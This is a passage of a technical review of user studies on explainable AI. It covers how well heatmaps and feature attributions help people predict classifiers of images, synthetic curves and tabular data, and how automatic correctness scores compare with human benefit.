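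Whether participants learned about the network, rather than just about leaves, is less certain. The researchers did not control for knowledge of leaves, since they expected lay people to have none. If the network classified most of the leaves correctly, people could learn to predict it by learning to tell the two families apart, with heatmaps showing them where to look. The same doubt applies to Arora and colleagues' list of cue words, which might have taught people about fake reviews in general. The husky classifier avoids this problem, because knowing more about wolves would not have helped participants predict it.

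The methods ranked differently on the two datasets. The plain gradient was the least useful method on huskies and wolves but among the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the network uses. The plain gradient breaks a large area such as a snowy background into scattered dots, which look like many small features. It does better with a thin vein, which Grad-CAM and occlusion blur. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results, and the methods scored close together on leaves. Integrated gradients scored 83.4 per cent, significantly above the baseline, while Grad-CAM's 82.6 per cent was not significantly above it. That difference is far too small to show that one method works and the other doesn't.

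### The heatmaps that ignored the network

The unrelated heatmaps were a placebo, like the random charts in Dinu and colleagues' study. If any coloured overlay helped by making people look harder at the images, this group should also have improved. It scored 58.6 per cent on huskies and wolves, while the groups shown heatmaps from the three methods with significant gains scored 74 to 82.5 per cent. On leaves, its score was within two points of the baseline.

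Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their experiment provides little evidence for this. The group with unrelated heatmaps scored about three points below the baseline group on huskies and wolves and four points below it on foxes, but slightly above it on leaves. With 30 people per group and 21 test images each, chance alone makes any such difference uncertain by at least five points in either direction, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups. Harm is still plausible, since a participant who trusts a misleading heatmap will look for the rule in the wrong place.

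### Why the foxes showed no benefit

None of the six methods helped people predict the fox classifier. The plain gradient group scored almost exactly the same as the baseline group, and the other five scored lower. The differences among the eight groups were no larger than chance would produce. The study could have missed a benefit of a few points for some methods, but not one as large as the gains on the other two datasets. Colin and colleagues note that Shen and Huang had also found heatmaps unhelpful on ImageNet in an earlier study.

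The researchers considered three explanations. One was that the heatmaps of foxes were less correct than the others, but the automatic correctness scores showed no evidence of this. Another was that they were too complicated to read. The researchers measured complexity by compressing each heatmap as a JPEG, since simpler pictures produce smaller files. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on huskies and wolves, but the pattern on leaves was unclear, and the heatmaps of foxes were not noticeably more complex than the rest.

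They favour the third explanation, that heatmaps show which regions of an image the network uses but not which properties of those regions it responds to. Knowing the region is enough when the important regions of the two classes look different, as snow and grass do. But a red fox's ear and a kit fox's ear look much alike, so a participant who knows that the ear matters still doesn't know which of its properties lead the network to answer one fox rather than the other.

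To test this, the researchers cut out the patches that each method marked as most important and measured how similar the patches from the two classes looked. They used LPIPS, which tracks human judgements of similarity well, and reversed it so that higher scores mean greater similarity. The scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Across all methods and datasets, heatmaps were less useful when the patches looked more alike. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop helping above some threshold of similarity.

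Their results include an exception. On leaves, integrated gradients significantly improved people's predictions, even though its similarity score of 0.411 was slightly higher than any method's score on foxes. The scores therefore don't show where a threshold lies, if there is one.

The lack of benefit on foxes is also weak evidence for any one explanation, because it comes from a single dataset that differed from the others in several ways. In the baseline group, accuracy rose over the three tests from 55.7 to 62.9 per cent on huskies and wolves and from 70.1 to 78.6 per cent on leaves, but on foxes it was 58.8 per cent in both the first and last tests. The network may confuse the two foxes in a way that people can't learn from 15 photographs, whatever help they get. To show that the limits of heatmaps were responsible instead, the researchers would have needed another type of explanation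 that did help with the same foxes.

Fel (2024), one of the researchers, later gave a less favourable summary of the work in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*. He describes attribution methods as good enough to expose biases in simple cases but of little use to real users in complex ones. He pursues two remedies. One is to train networks to rely on the same features as people do, on the theory that part of the problem lies in the networks. The other, a method called CRAFT, extracts recurring visual patterns from a network and scores the importance of each, so that the explanation shows what the network detects as well as where.

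### Automatic scores and human benefit

Experiments with people are slow, so most researchers use automatic scores to compare attribution methods. User studies would hardly be needed if these scores predicted which heatmaps help people.

Colin and colleagues tested Deletion, the most common correctness score. It removes pixels from the image in the order that the heatmap ranks them and records how quickly the network's score for the class falls. A fast fall suggests that the heatmap highlights the pixels the network relies on. Deletion did not predict how useful a method was to participants. On huskies and leaves, some of the methods with the best Deletion scores were among the least useful. Two other correctness scores, Insertion and μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better.

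These comparisons included only six methods per dataset. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in size to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. The researchers' suggestion that pursuing higher correctness scores may make heatmaps less useful therefore goes beyond the evidence. It is safer to conclude that nobody should choose a method for human users based on its Deletion score.

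Other image studies also found little connection between automatic scores and human performance. The largest of these, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), showed 320 lay people photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked them to judge whether the label was right. This resembles the failure-prediction task in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, though it is not simulation. Three common automatic scores correlated poorly with how accurately people judged the labels.

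All three scores measure whether the heatmap overlaps a box a person drew around the object, not whether the heatmap is correct. A correct heatmap for the husky classifier would highlight the snow and score badly, even though such a heatmap is what helped people understand that classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues also included a heatmap made without using the classifier, by a separate network trained to find the most prominent object in a picture. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on photographs of dog breeds, including some images altered to fool the classifier.

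| Help shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |

Extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's confidence, made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. Grad-CAM, the most useful method for predicting the husky classifier, was no better on this task than a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier. How much a method helps people evidently depends on the task and the images as well as on the method. Impressions from pilot studies are also an unreliable guide to which methods will help. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP because the heatmaps looked too noisy to be useful,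 yet plain gradients and integrated gradients were among the three methods that significantly helped participants in Colin and colleagues' leaf task.

Two more papers used psychophysics, the controlled measurement of how people respond to stimuli, to compare automatic scores with human performance. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) found that the automatic scores did not rank the methods consistently or reflect how useful the explanations were to people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) reached the same conclusion.

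The automatic scores may measure correctness badly, so these results do not show that correctness is irrelevant to people. Deletion has to replace the removed pixels, for example with black or grey, and it favours attribution methods that use the same replacement internally. The altered images may also be unlike the network's training images, and the network's score could fall for that reason alone. Studies avoid both problems when the researchers know the correct heatmap in advance and can degrade it by a chosen amount.

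## Explanations known to be correct: a synthetic heatmap study and a time series study

An inaccurate attribution will mislead anyone who uses it to predict a network. Some of the failures so far may therefore come from errors in LIME or Grad-CAM that a more accurate method would avoid. Two results count against this possibility. Eight exact weights did not help people predict apartment prices, and the exact weights of a logistic regression did not help Arora and colleagues' participants guess its predictions. But people using weights have to do arithmetic or remember many words, while people using a correct heatmap mainly have to look in the right place.

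Two studies tested heatmaps whose content the researchers controlled. One used artificial heatmaps that indicated the right answer. The other used artificial data, so the researchers knew which heatmap was correct and could make it less correct by measured amounts.

### Heatmaps that indicate the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* gave two tasks to 43 people with some experience of machine learning. In the first, *model selection*, participants compared two image classifiers meant to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one on correctly labelled photographs and the other with cars, vans and trucks as its positive examples, so the second was really a car detector. Participants studied 32 photographs with both models' answers, then answered 15 questions. Twelve asked which model was more likely to classify a given photograph correctly.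 The other three asked which model a company should use at a station, depending on whether the company most wanted to avoid false alarms or missed vehicles.

The second task, counterfactual simulation, used only the correctly trained model. A program blurred a randomly placed rectangle covering 36 per cent of each photograph. Participants saw the original photograph, the model's answer and the blurred version, and predicted whether the blur would change the answer. They again studied 32 examples and then answered 12 test questions.

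One group saw no heatmaps. The other six groups saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a set of rules the researchers wrote, which they call an oracle. For each type, one group saw the heatmaps only in the training phase, and another saw them in both phases. The researchers excluded one person who misunderstood the directions, which left about six people in each group.

For model selection, the synthetic heatmaps followed three rules. If a model reported a train or bus, its heatmap highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular patch if the photograph contained no vehicle. If a model reported nothing, its heatmap highlighted some other object. If both models gave the same answer, both heatmaps highlighted the same object, more brightly for the more confident model.

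The difference between the two heatmaps therefore always indicated the right choice, but participants had to know how to read it. A highlight on the train marked the better model when the photograph showed a train, but when it showed only a car, a highlight on the car marked the model that had mistaken it for a bus. One participant described almost this strategy, choosing model B whenever model A highlighted a car. Others read the heatmaps differently, including one who decided that model A used straight lines and model B used rough edges.

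The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The 95 per cent margins are 9 to 10 points for model selection and 10 to 12 points for counterfactual simulation.

| Heatmap | Phases with heatmaps | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad | Training | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad | Training and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Training | 68.6 | 63.1 |
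| Grad-CAM | Training and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Synthetic | Training | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Synthetic | Training and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

No group differed significantly from the group without heatmaps after a Bonferroni correction lowered the threshold to .0083. Participants who could see the synthetic heatmaps during the test scored 7.8 points higher at model selection (p = .249) and 11.2 points higher at counterfactual simulation (p = .171).

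The model selection result shows that at least some participants failed to decode the synthetic heatmaps. Anyone who had decoded them would have answered all 12 photograph questions correctly and scored at least 80 per cent, even with three wrong answers about the station, but the group averaged 75.6 per cent. As in the apartment study, people got questions wrong even though the answer was on the screen.

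The study is much too small to show that the synthetic heatmaps were useless. The published margins imply an interval of about −5 to +21 points for the gain in model selection, which includes a gain as large as Grad-CAM's on huskies and wolves. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the margins match those for 90 independent answers per group, but the 90 answers came from six people, and one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. The researchers acknowledge that they could not have detected "very small improvements", but they could easily have missed large ones too.

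The group that saw SmoothGrad heatmaps in both phases had the lowest score in the table. At model selection, it scored 19 points below the group without heatmaps (p = .010), a difference that narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold. The group that saw SmoothGrad heatmaps only in training had the highest score. With five or six people in each group, a few individuals could account for this contrast, but the written answers suggest a possible cause. Seven of the 18 participants who saw heatmaps only in training said they had compared test photographs with similar examples, while only one of the 18 who also had heatmaps in the test said so. Participants who had heatmaps during the test may have tried to interpret them and neglected the record of what each model had got right. One of them assumed that a model was confused if its heatmap marked many pixels as important.

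For counterfactual simulation, the synthetic heatmaps were a weaker test. They highlighted a vehicle if the model had reported a train or bus, and showed a random scatter otherwise. But the screen already showed the model's answer, and participants could find the vehicle themselves, so the heatmap added almost no information. The lack of a clear gain on this task is therefore weak evidence about how much an informative heatmap could help.

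### Describing the models

At the end of each task, participants wrote down how they thought the models worked, and the researchers counted how many mentioned the most important pattern in that task. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Pattern | No heatmap | SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model mistakes cars for trains and buses | 1 of 6 | 3 of 24 | 5 of 12 |
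| Blurring never turns a negative answer into a positive one | 5 of 6 | 3 of 24 | 4 of 12 |

The researchers conclude in their abstract that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately. The evidence is the first row, where five of 12 people with synthetic heatmaps noticed the confusion about cars, compared with one of six without heatmaps. If the heatmaps had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about three times in ten. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did not improve the descriptions at all.

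The second row shows the opposite effect, which is harder to attribute to chance. Nearly everyone without heatmaps noticed that negative answers stayed negative, but only an eighth of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 500. The researchers acknowledge that explanations can cause people to miss simple patterns. Some participants with Grad-CAM instead offered elaborate theories about the angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour.

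Participants' descriptions and predictions did not match well in either task. Five of the 12 people with synthetic heatmaps could say what was wrong with the worse model, yet their groups were not clearly better at choosing between the models. In the blurring task, half the test photographs contained no train or bus. If the model had correctly given a negative answer for all of these, someone who knew that negative answers never change would have got that half right. Guessing on the rest would have brought their score to about 75 per cent. The group without heatmaps scored 56.9 per cent, although five of its six members stated this rule. Perhaps they worked it out only when the researchers asked for a description after the test. Alqaraawi and colleagues found a similar gap with cats and horses: heatmaps greatly changed the features people listed but barely improved their predictions.

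### Curves with a hidden peak or valley

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the correctness of a heatmap while keeping its appearance the same. Earlier comparisons of correctness scores across image methods could not isolate correctness, because the heatmaps also differed in how noisy or detailed they looked.

Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through the research recruitment platform Prolific. On all 40 trials, participants saw a curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether an AI would assign the curve to class A or class B. They learned the AI's answer after each of the 20 training trials, but not after the 20 test trials. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 50. For one group, the heatmap covered exactly the part of the curve that determined its class. For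 the others, it covered 85, 70 or 55 per cent of that part and also covered an irrelevant stretch beside it.

Each curve $x$ had 200 points and was the sum of two components:

$$x = n + f$$

Here $n$ is a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a small random amount at each point. The component $f$ is zero except in a randomly placed window of 30 points, where it forms a peak of height 1 for curves in class A or a valley of depth 1 for curves in class B.

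The random walk hides the window from anyone who doesn't know where to look. With steps of 0.15, it typically drifts by about $0.15 \times \sqrt{30}$, or 0.8, over 30 points, so the finished curve contains many bumps and dips of about the same size as the real one.

To make a heatmap, the researchers marked the window, added noise to 30 per cent of the points and smoothed the result so that it resembled a real attribution. For the less correct heatmaps, they moved the mark left or right before adding the noise. At 70 per cent correctness, for example, they moved it by 30 per cent of its width. Everyone saw the same legend and colours.

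### Why the heatmap cannot give away the class

Participants saw a heatmap for the very curve they had to classify, which in many studies would leak the answer. Here it could not, because a peak and a valley in the same position produced the same heatmap and the researchers chose the position without regard to the class. If $M$ is the heatmap,

$$\Pr(\text{class A} \mid M) = \Pr(\text{class A}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

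A participant who looked only at the colours would have scored 50 per cent on average, however much they practised. To do better, participants had to use the heatmap to find the relevant part of the curve and then look at its shape.

Unlike film reviews, the abstract curves also gave participants no chance to rely on what they already knew.

Baer and colleagues achieved this control by not using a trained model. The "AI" always gave the class used to generate the curve, so learning to predict the AI was the same as learning to classify the curves. With a real model, such as the husky classifier that relied on the background, these can be different tasks. The curve study cannot show how people respond to a correct heatmap of a model like that. Baer and colleagues propose varying the AI's accuracy separately from the correctness of its explanations.

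### Accuracy falls towards chance

The table gives the average accuracy of each group in the test phase. The standard deviation measures how much individuals differed from one another.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0 | 23.7 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4 | 13.1 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5 | 12.5 |

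The researchers had preregistered five comparisons and applied two tests to each. If $d$ is the accuracy of the less correct group minus that of the more correct group, and SE is the standard error of $d$, the test statistics are

$$t_0 = \frac{d}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_\Delta = \frac{d + 0.10}{\text{SE}}$$

A strongly negative $t_0$ indicates that accuracy fell. A strongly positive $t_\Delta$ rules out a fall of 10 percentage points or more (two extra mistakes in 20 trials). The second test is useful because a study can fail to detect a fall if it is too small.

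| Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | Accuracy fell |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | Accuracy fell |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | Accuracy fell |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 (−7.0 to 3.2) | Any fall was below 10 points |

Correctness clearly affected forward simulation in this task. The researchers did not correct for making five comparisons, but all three significant falls would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. They call these falls "meaningful" because each was significant and they could not rule out a fall of 10 points or more. The best estimate of the fall from 85 to 70 per cent correctness is below 10 points.

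Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent correctness, below which further errors make little difference, but a steady decline to chance would fit the data equally well. Between 100 and 70 per cent, two equal steps in correctness lowered participants' accuracy by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points. At 70 per cent, accuracy was already within five points of chance, so it had almost no room to fall further. In an easier task, the difference between 70 and 55 per cent might matter.

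Correctness here means overlap with a region that the researchers put into the data, and it isn't interchangeable with scores such as Deletion. Nobody knows where LIME, Grad-CAM or integrated gradients would fall on this scale. The study shows that errors in a heatmap can be large enough to remove most of its value, but not that existing methods fail because they are below 70 per cent.

The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it does not directly measure how much a correct heatmap helps. The researchers designed the curves to give no useful clues on their own but did not test this. If the design worked, a group without heatmaps would have scored about 50 per cent, and the benefit of a fully correct heatmap would be about 19 points. Without such a group, the researchers also can't tell whether the heatmaps at 70 and 55 per cent were just uninformative or drew attention away from useful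 parts of the curve. Colin and colleagues had suggested that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the curve study cannot test this.

### Most people did not learn from correct heatmaps

Fully correct heatmaps seem to have helped some participants a great deal and others hardly at all. The group that saw them averaged 69 per cent, but 23 of its 51 members got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many of the others scored close to chance. If those 23 averaged 90 per cent, the other 28 must have averaged about 52.

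The spread of the scores supports this. If everyone had guessed on all 20 trials, the standard deviation would have been about 11 points. It was only slightly higher in the groups with 70 and 55 per cent correctness, where nobody scored above 75 per cent. In the fully correct group, it was more than twice as high. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 17.3, and the wider spread is one reason the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive.

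The participants who succeeded probably learned quickly, since the fully correct group's running average in the training phase was reliably above chance by the seventh trial. The other three groups' averages never clearly rose above chance.

We don't know why more than half the participants failed with correct heatmaps. The rule was simple, but the heatmap showed only where to look, so participants had to work out for themselves what was important there. Colin and colleagues gave the same reason for the failure of heatmaps on foxes. The curve study is stronger evidence for this explanation because its heatmaps were correct. However, some participants may not have tried hard. They worked online for a fixed £3, and half finished in less than 12 minutes and 18 seconds, although the researchers had allowed 20 minutes. Noise in the curves could also have made some trials ambiguous even for someone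 who knew the rule, but it can't explain the scores near chance, because 23 people scored 80 per cent or more.

### Predicting the AI without being able to describe it

After the test, participants wrote down what pattern they thought the AI used. Two of the researchers classified the answers independently, agreed on 86.5 per cent of them and settled the rest by discussion. They counted an answer as correct if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve or the position of the highlight. A third category included people who saw no pattern or described only the heatmap.

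| Correctness of heatmap | Named the right rule | Named a wrong rule | Named no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Only 14 of the 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps named the right rule. Twelve of these 14 also correctly predicted at least 80 per cent of the AI's answers, so people who knew the rule usually predicted well. But another 11 people in the group predicted that well without naming the right rule, and nine of them named a wrong one.

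These 11 people may have learned a trick for using the heatmap without understanding what the AI did, such as associating a certain look under the highlight with class A. Or they may have known the rule but described it badly. Someone who correctly sorted peaks from valleys might still write about an upward "trend" and be marked wrong. One written question can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking participants to draw a new curve for each class would test their knowledge better because it wouldn't depend on their choice of words.

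The written answers also suggest that the less correct heatmaps kept most participants from discovering the rule. Only six of the 98 people with heatmaps at 70 or 55 per cent correctness named it. A participant who knew the rule could often have applied it even at 55 per cent by looking slightly to either side of the highlight, because the researchers had moved the highlight by less than half its width and it still covered the middle of the peak or valley.

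When the heatmaps were 85 per cent correct, participants seem to have had more trouble applying the rule than finding it. More people named the rule than in the fully correct group, but only eight of the 17 who named it reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 12 of 14 in the fully correct group. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference. If the difference is real, a small error in the heatmap makes people worse at applying the rule, even though they can still find it. To test this, researchers could train people on correct heatmaps and then test them on displaced ones. The curve study instead gave each participant the same level of correctness in both phases.

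Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the heatmap, saying, for example, that the AI focused on the hot areas. They seem to have tried to explain the colours instead of using them to interpret the curve. A sentence of instruction might have helped them, but a more correct heatmap would not have.

### When ratings tracked accuracy

Participants also rated the explanations by agreeing or disagreeing with five statements, including one about whether they understood how the AI worked. In the fully correct group, 59 per cent agreed with that statement. So did 40 per cent of the group at 70 per cent correctness and 37 per cent of the group at 55 per cent, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI.

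The film review study found no clear relation between ratings and correct predictions. Baer and colleagues found a weak to moderate relation, but only in the fully correct group, where the correlations between the five ratings and accuracy ranged from .28 to .43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. When they split the fully correct group at 80 per cent accuracy, the correlations were .21 to .33 among the more accurate participants and −.15 to .10 among the rest.

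For the groups with 70 and 55 per cent correctness, correlations near zero between ratings and accuracy were almost inevitable, because nearly everyone was guessing and differences in accuracy were mostly luck. The same applies to the less successful part of the fully correct group. The group with 85 per cent correctness is more informative, because its members did differ in how well they predicted the AI, yet most of their ratings were unrelated to their accuracy. But with about 50 people in each group, a correlation is uncertain by almost .3 in either direction. It is too early to say that ratings become trustworthy when explanations are correct, and researchers who use a real model usually can't tell whether its explanations are correct.

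### An exact attribution can be right about the wrong question

Both studies treat correctness as a single property that a heatmap has more or less of. For counterfactual simulation, it also matters how far the edited input is from the original. An invented function with one feature shows why:

$$f(x) = x + 0.3\sin(10x)$$

The output rises steadily in the long run but has small waves on top. At some points its slope is −2, so an exact local attribution correctly indicates that a tiny increase in $x$ lowers the output. But if $x$ increases by 1, the output always rises by at least 0.4, because the trend adds 1 and the waves subtract at most 0.6. A participant who used the local slope to predict the effect of this larger increase would get the direction wrong, while one who knew only the general trend would get it right.

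Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested people on functions of this kind. They wrote the functions themselves, as Baer and colleagues did with their curves, and could therefore calculate the attributions directly or search for good ones. Some attributions were as faithful as possible to the function near each input. Others were as faithful as possible on condition that they were *robust*, meaning that they hardly changed between neighbouring inputs. The researchers measured the lack of robustness as

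$$\max_{\|x - x'\| \le r} \frac{\|w - w'\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are the attributions for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that are no more than a distance $r$ apart. On a function with waves, the faithful attributions follow each wave and the robust ones follow the trend. A third type used as few features as possible, and a fourth was both robust and limited to few features.

The participants acted as doctors for imaginary aliens. For counterfactual simulation, they decided whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall after one of its measurements changed. For forward simulation, they decided whether an alien was healthy. They had 10 training examples and 30 test questions, and saw attributions throughout. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of 10 participants for each type of attribution in each task.

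On forward simulation without time pressure, people did better with faithful attributions than with those that were both robust and limited to few features (p = .01), which agrees with Baer and colleagues' finding that correctness helps. On counterfactual simulation, where the function had waves, people did best with robust attributions. Across all participants, however, this advantage was significant only over the attributions with few features. The advantage over faithful attributions was significant only among the better-performing half of each group.

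That last comparison is weak evidence because it compares people on the same score used to select them. Nofshin and colleagues also used simulated participants to choose test questions that were likely to show the differences they expected. Their results are best read as showing that the most faithful attribution need not be the most useful for every task. They also saw the same division among participants as Baer and colleagues did. In one task, some people got nearly all 30 questions right, while others got about 15, the score expected from guessing.

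## Tables of features: how participants reason with attributions, and whether they can flip a prediction

The curve study couldn't show why so many people failed to predict the AI even with correct heatmaps. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim of the National University of Singapore studied how people reason about such predictions. They asked participants to think aloud while predicting, wrote a computer model of each line of reasoning, and checked which model best matched the answers of a larger group. They used tables, in which every feature has a name and a value, so participants didn't have to work out what a highlighted region contained.

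### Four ways to use a row of bars

Twenty undergraduates from various subjects took part in the think-aloud study, in two sessions of ten cases each. For each case, they predicted the AI's answer from the features alone, predicted again with an explanation if the session included one, and then saw the answer. The published examples concern an AI that rates wines from five features: vinegar taint, sulphur dioxide, pH, sulphates and alcohol. The researchers called its two answers Type 1 and Type 2 so that knowing one meant a bad wine would not sway participants.

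The explanations came in two forms. A *signed attribution* gave each feature a bar whose colour showed which type the feature favoured and whose length showed how strongly. An unsigned version, which the researchers call *importance*, kept only the scores that supported the AI's answer:

$$a_r^+ = \max(0, a_r)$$

Here $a_r$ is the score of feature $r$, positive if the feature supports the AI's answer and negative if it counts against the answer. Features with negative scores got no bar, and the colours no longer indicated a type.

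Everyone who saw signed bars reasoned by roughly adding them up. One participant chose Type 1 because alcohol had "a very large red bar", and another just counted the bars of each colour.

Some people who saw importance bars still added up the scores, but they had to decide for themselves which type each feature favoured. One thought that high sulphates pointed to Type 2 but that the other features together outweighed them. Others used the bars to choose which features to look at, then tried to recall similar cases. One saw that alcohol and sulphates had the longest bars, remembered a wine with similar values for both, and chose Type 2.

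A few people looked for patterns in the scores alone. One concluded that a wine was Type 1 whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, without considering how much of either the wine contained. This approach is unreliable because a feature's effect depends on its value. Some people ignored the explanation and looked at the same few features in every case, as people without explanations did. One of them had relied on the importance bars at first but stopped because they sometimes led to wrong predictions.

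The participants who weighed importance bars against each other had probably misunderstood the display. Every visible bar supported the same answer by the researchers' definition, so anyone who knew which type a single highlighted value favoured could have answered immediately. The tutorial described the bars only as showing how much importance the AI assigned to each feature and didn't mention that the bars for opposing features had been removed.

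### Accuracy with and without the bars

The main study recruited 335 people through Prolific and assigned each to one of three datasets, again with five features per case. In the first, a small neural network predicted wine quality. In the second, XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, predicted income from age, years of education, marital status, sex and capital gains. In the third, XGBoost predicted the type of tree cover on a patch of forest from elevation, angle, hillshade and the distances to water and to a road. LIME generated the explanations for wine and income, and SHAP generated those for forests.

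Participants saw either no explanations, importance bars or signed bars. Each of the two sessions began with ten training cases, in which participants predicted the AI's answer and then saw it. They then completed two blocks of 18 test cases without feedback. The groups with explanations saw the bars in only one of these blocks, and the order of the blocks was random. Each participant made 72 test predictions in total.

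The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Bold marks results significantly above those of the group without explanations, in a test that corrects for comparing every pair of conditions.

| Explanation | During the test | Incomes | Forests | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| Importance | Hidden | 73.7 | 58.6 | **69.1** |
| Signed attribution | Hidden | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
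| Importance | Visible | **80.1** | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Signed attribution | Visible | **85.8** | **94.7** | **83.8** |

After the explanations were removed, participants who had trained with them scored higher than the control group in five of six comparisons, and by about five points on average across all six. Only one of the six differences was significant, the 7.8-point gain for importance bars on wine, yet the researchers report as a general trend that participants who had trained with explanations significantly outperformed the control group. On forests, training with explanations made practically no difference.

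The control group was too small to support firm conclusions from these comparisons. For every person who saw no explanation, the researchers assigned four to importance bars and two to signed bars, because they wanted enough data on each way of reasoning. Those proportions imply only about 16 people per dataset in the control group. After training, signed attributions raised accuracy on incomes by an estimated 11.3 points, but even this difference was not significant. LIME's gain on income data in Hase and Bansal's study was almost exactly the same.

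While the bars were visible, signed bars beat importance bars by 33 points on forests and 18 points on wine, both significant, and by an inconclusive 6 points on incomes. Once the bars were hidden, the signed group scored about two points below the importance group on forests and wine. The researchers suggest that image heatmaps may also lose value when they discard negative scores, as Grad-CAM does. The image studies did not test this, and Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the husky classifier.

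### Reading the answer off the screen

Much of the gain from visible signed bars is probably leakage. Each colour stands for one of the two possible answers, so a participant can compare the total lengths of the red and blue bars and pick the longer total, without knowing what sulphates are or how the AI uses them. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the AI's output for a case and its average output, so their sum is a very good guide to the answer. LIME scores do this only approximately. This difference may explain why accuracy was highest on forests, though the datasets and AIs also differed.

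The forest results show that such success can involve little learning. Participants predicted 94.7 per cent of the AI's answers when signed bars were on the screen, but only 56.6 per cent when the bars were hidden. The latter score was slightly lower than the control group's, although the participants saw the bars 56 times over the two sessions.

Screening also limits how far the results apply. The researchers excluded another 165 people, a third of those who started, because they failed questions about the tutorial. For one question, people had to pick the two features with bars towards Type 2. People who can't read the bars would presumably gain less from them, so the reported accuracy describes users who already understood the display. The screening may also have made the groups unequal, because the control group had no explanations to be tested on. If that group faced fewer questions,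 it may have kept more careless or confused people, which would exaggerate the benefit of explanations.

People with explanations also predicted each training case twice, once before the bars appeared and once after, while the control group predicted each case only once. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from thinking about each case twice.

### Inferring a strategy from 18 answers

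The 335 participants did not think aloud, so the researchers inferred their reasoning from their answers. They wrote a simulated participant for each strategy. Most of these work by memory: they compare the new case $x$ with each remembered case $x'$, giving it the weight

$$S(x, x') = e^{-\alpha\, d(x,x')}\,(\Delta t)^{-0.5}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two cases, $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the participant saw the old case. A memory four times as old therefore counts half as much, and very old ones drop out altogether. The probability of answering Type 1 is the share of the total weight that belongs to remembered Type 1 cases.

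The strategies differ in how they measure the distance between cases. A simulated participant who ignores explanations compares the same features for every case, the ones that have best separated the two types so far. One who uses the importance bars to find similar cases compares only the features with the longest bars, and these features change from case to case. One who looks for patterns in the scores compares the scores instead of the feature values.

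Adding up attributions needs a different formula:

$$P(\text{Type 1}) = \sigma\Big(\zeta \sum_r a_r^+ y_r\Big)$$

Here $y_r$ is +1 if the participant thinks feature $r$ favours Type 1 and −1 if they think it favours Type 2. $\zeta$ sets how decisively they follow the total, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The participant can read $y_r$ off the screen if the bars are signed, but otherwise must estimate it from remembered cases with similar values.

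For each block of 18 answers, the researchers adjusted every strategy's parameters to fit the answers as well as possible, then selected the strategy with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $L$ is the probability the strategy gives to the participant's actual answers, and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term penalises flexible strategies, which can fit almost anything. Pure guessing was also a candidate, and it fitted 14.2 per cent of participants best. The researchers left these people out of their analysis of strategies.

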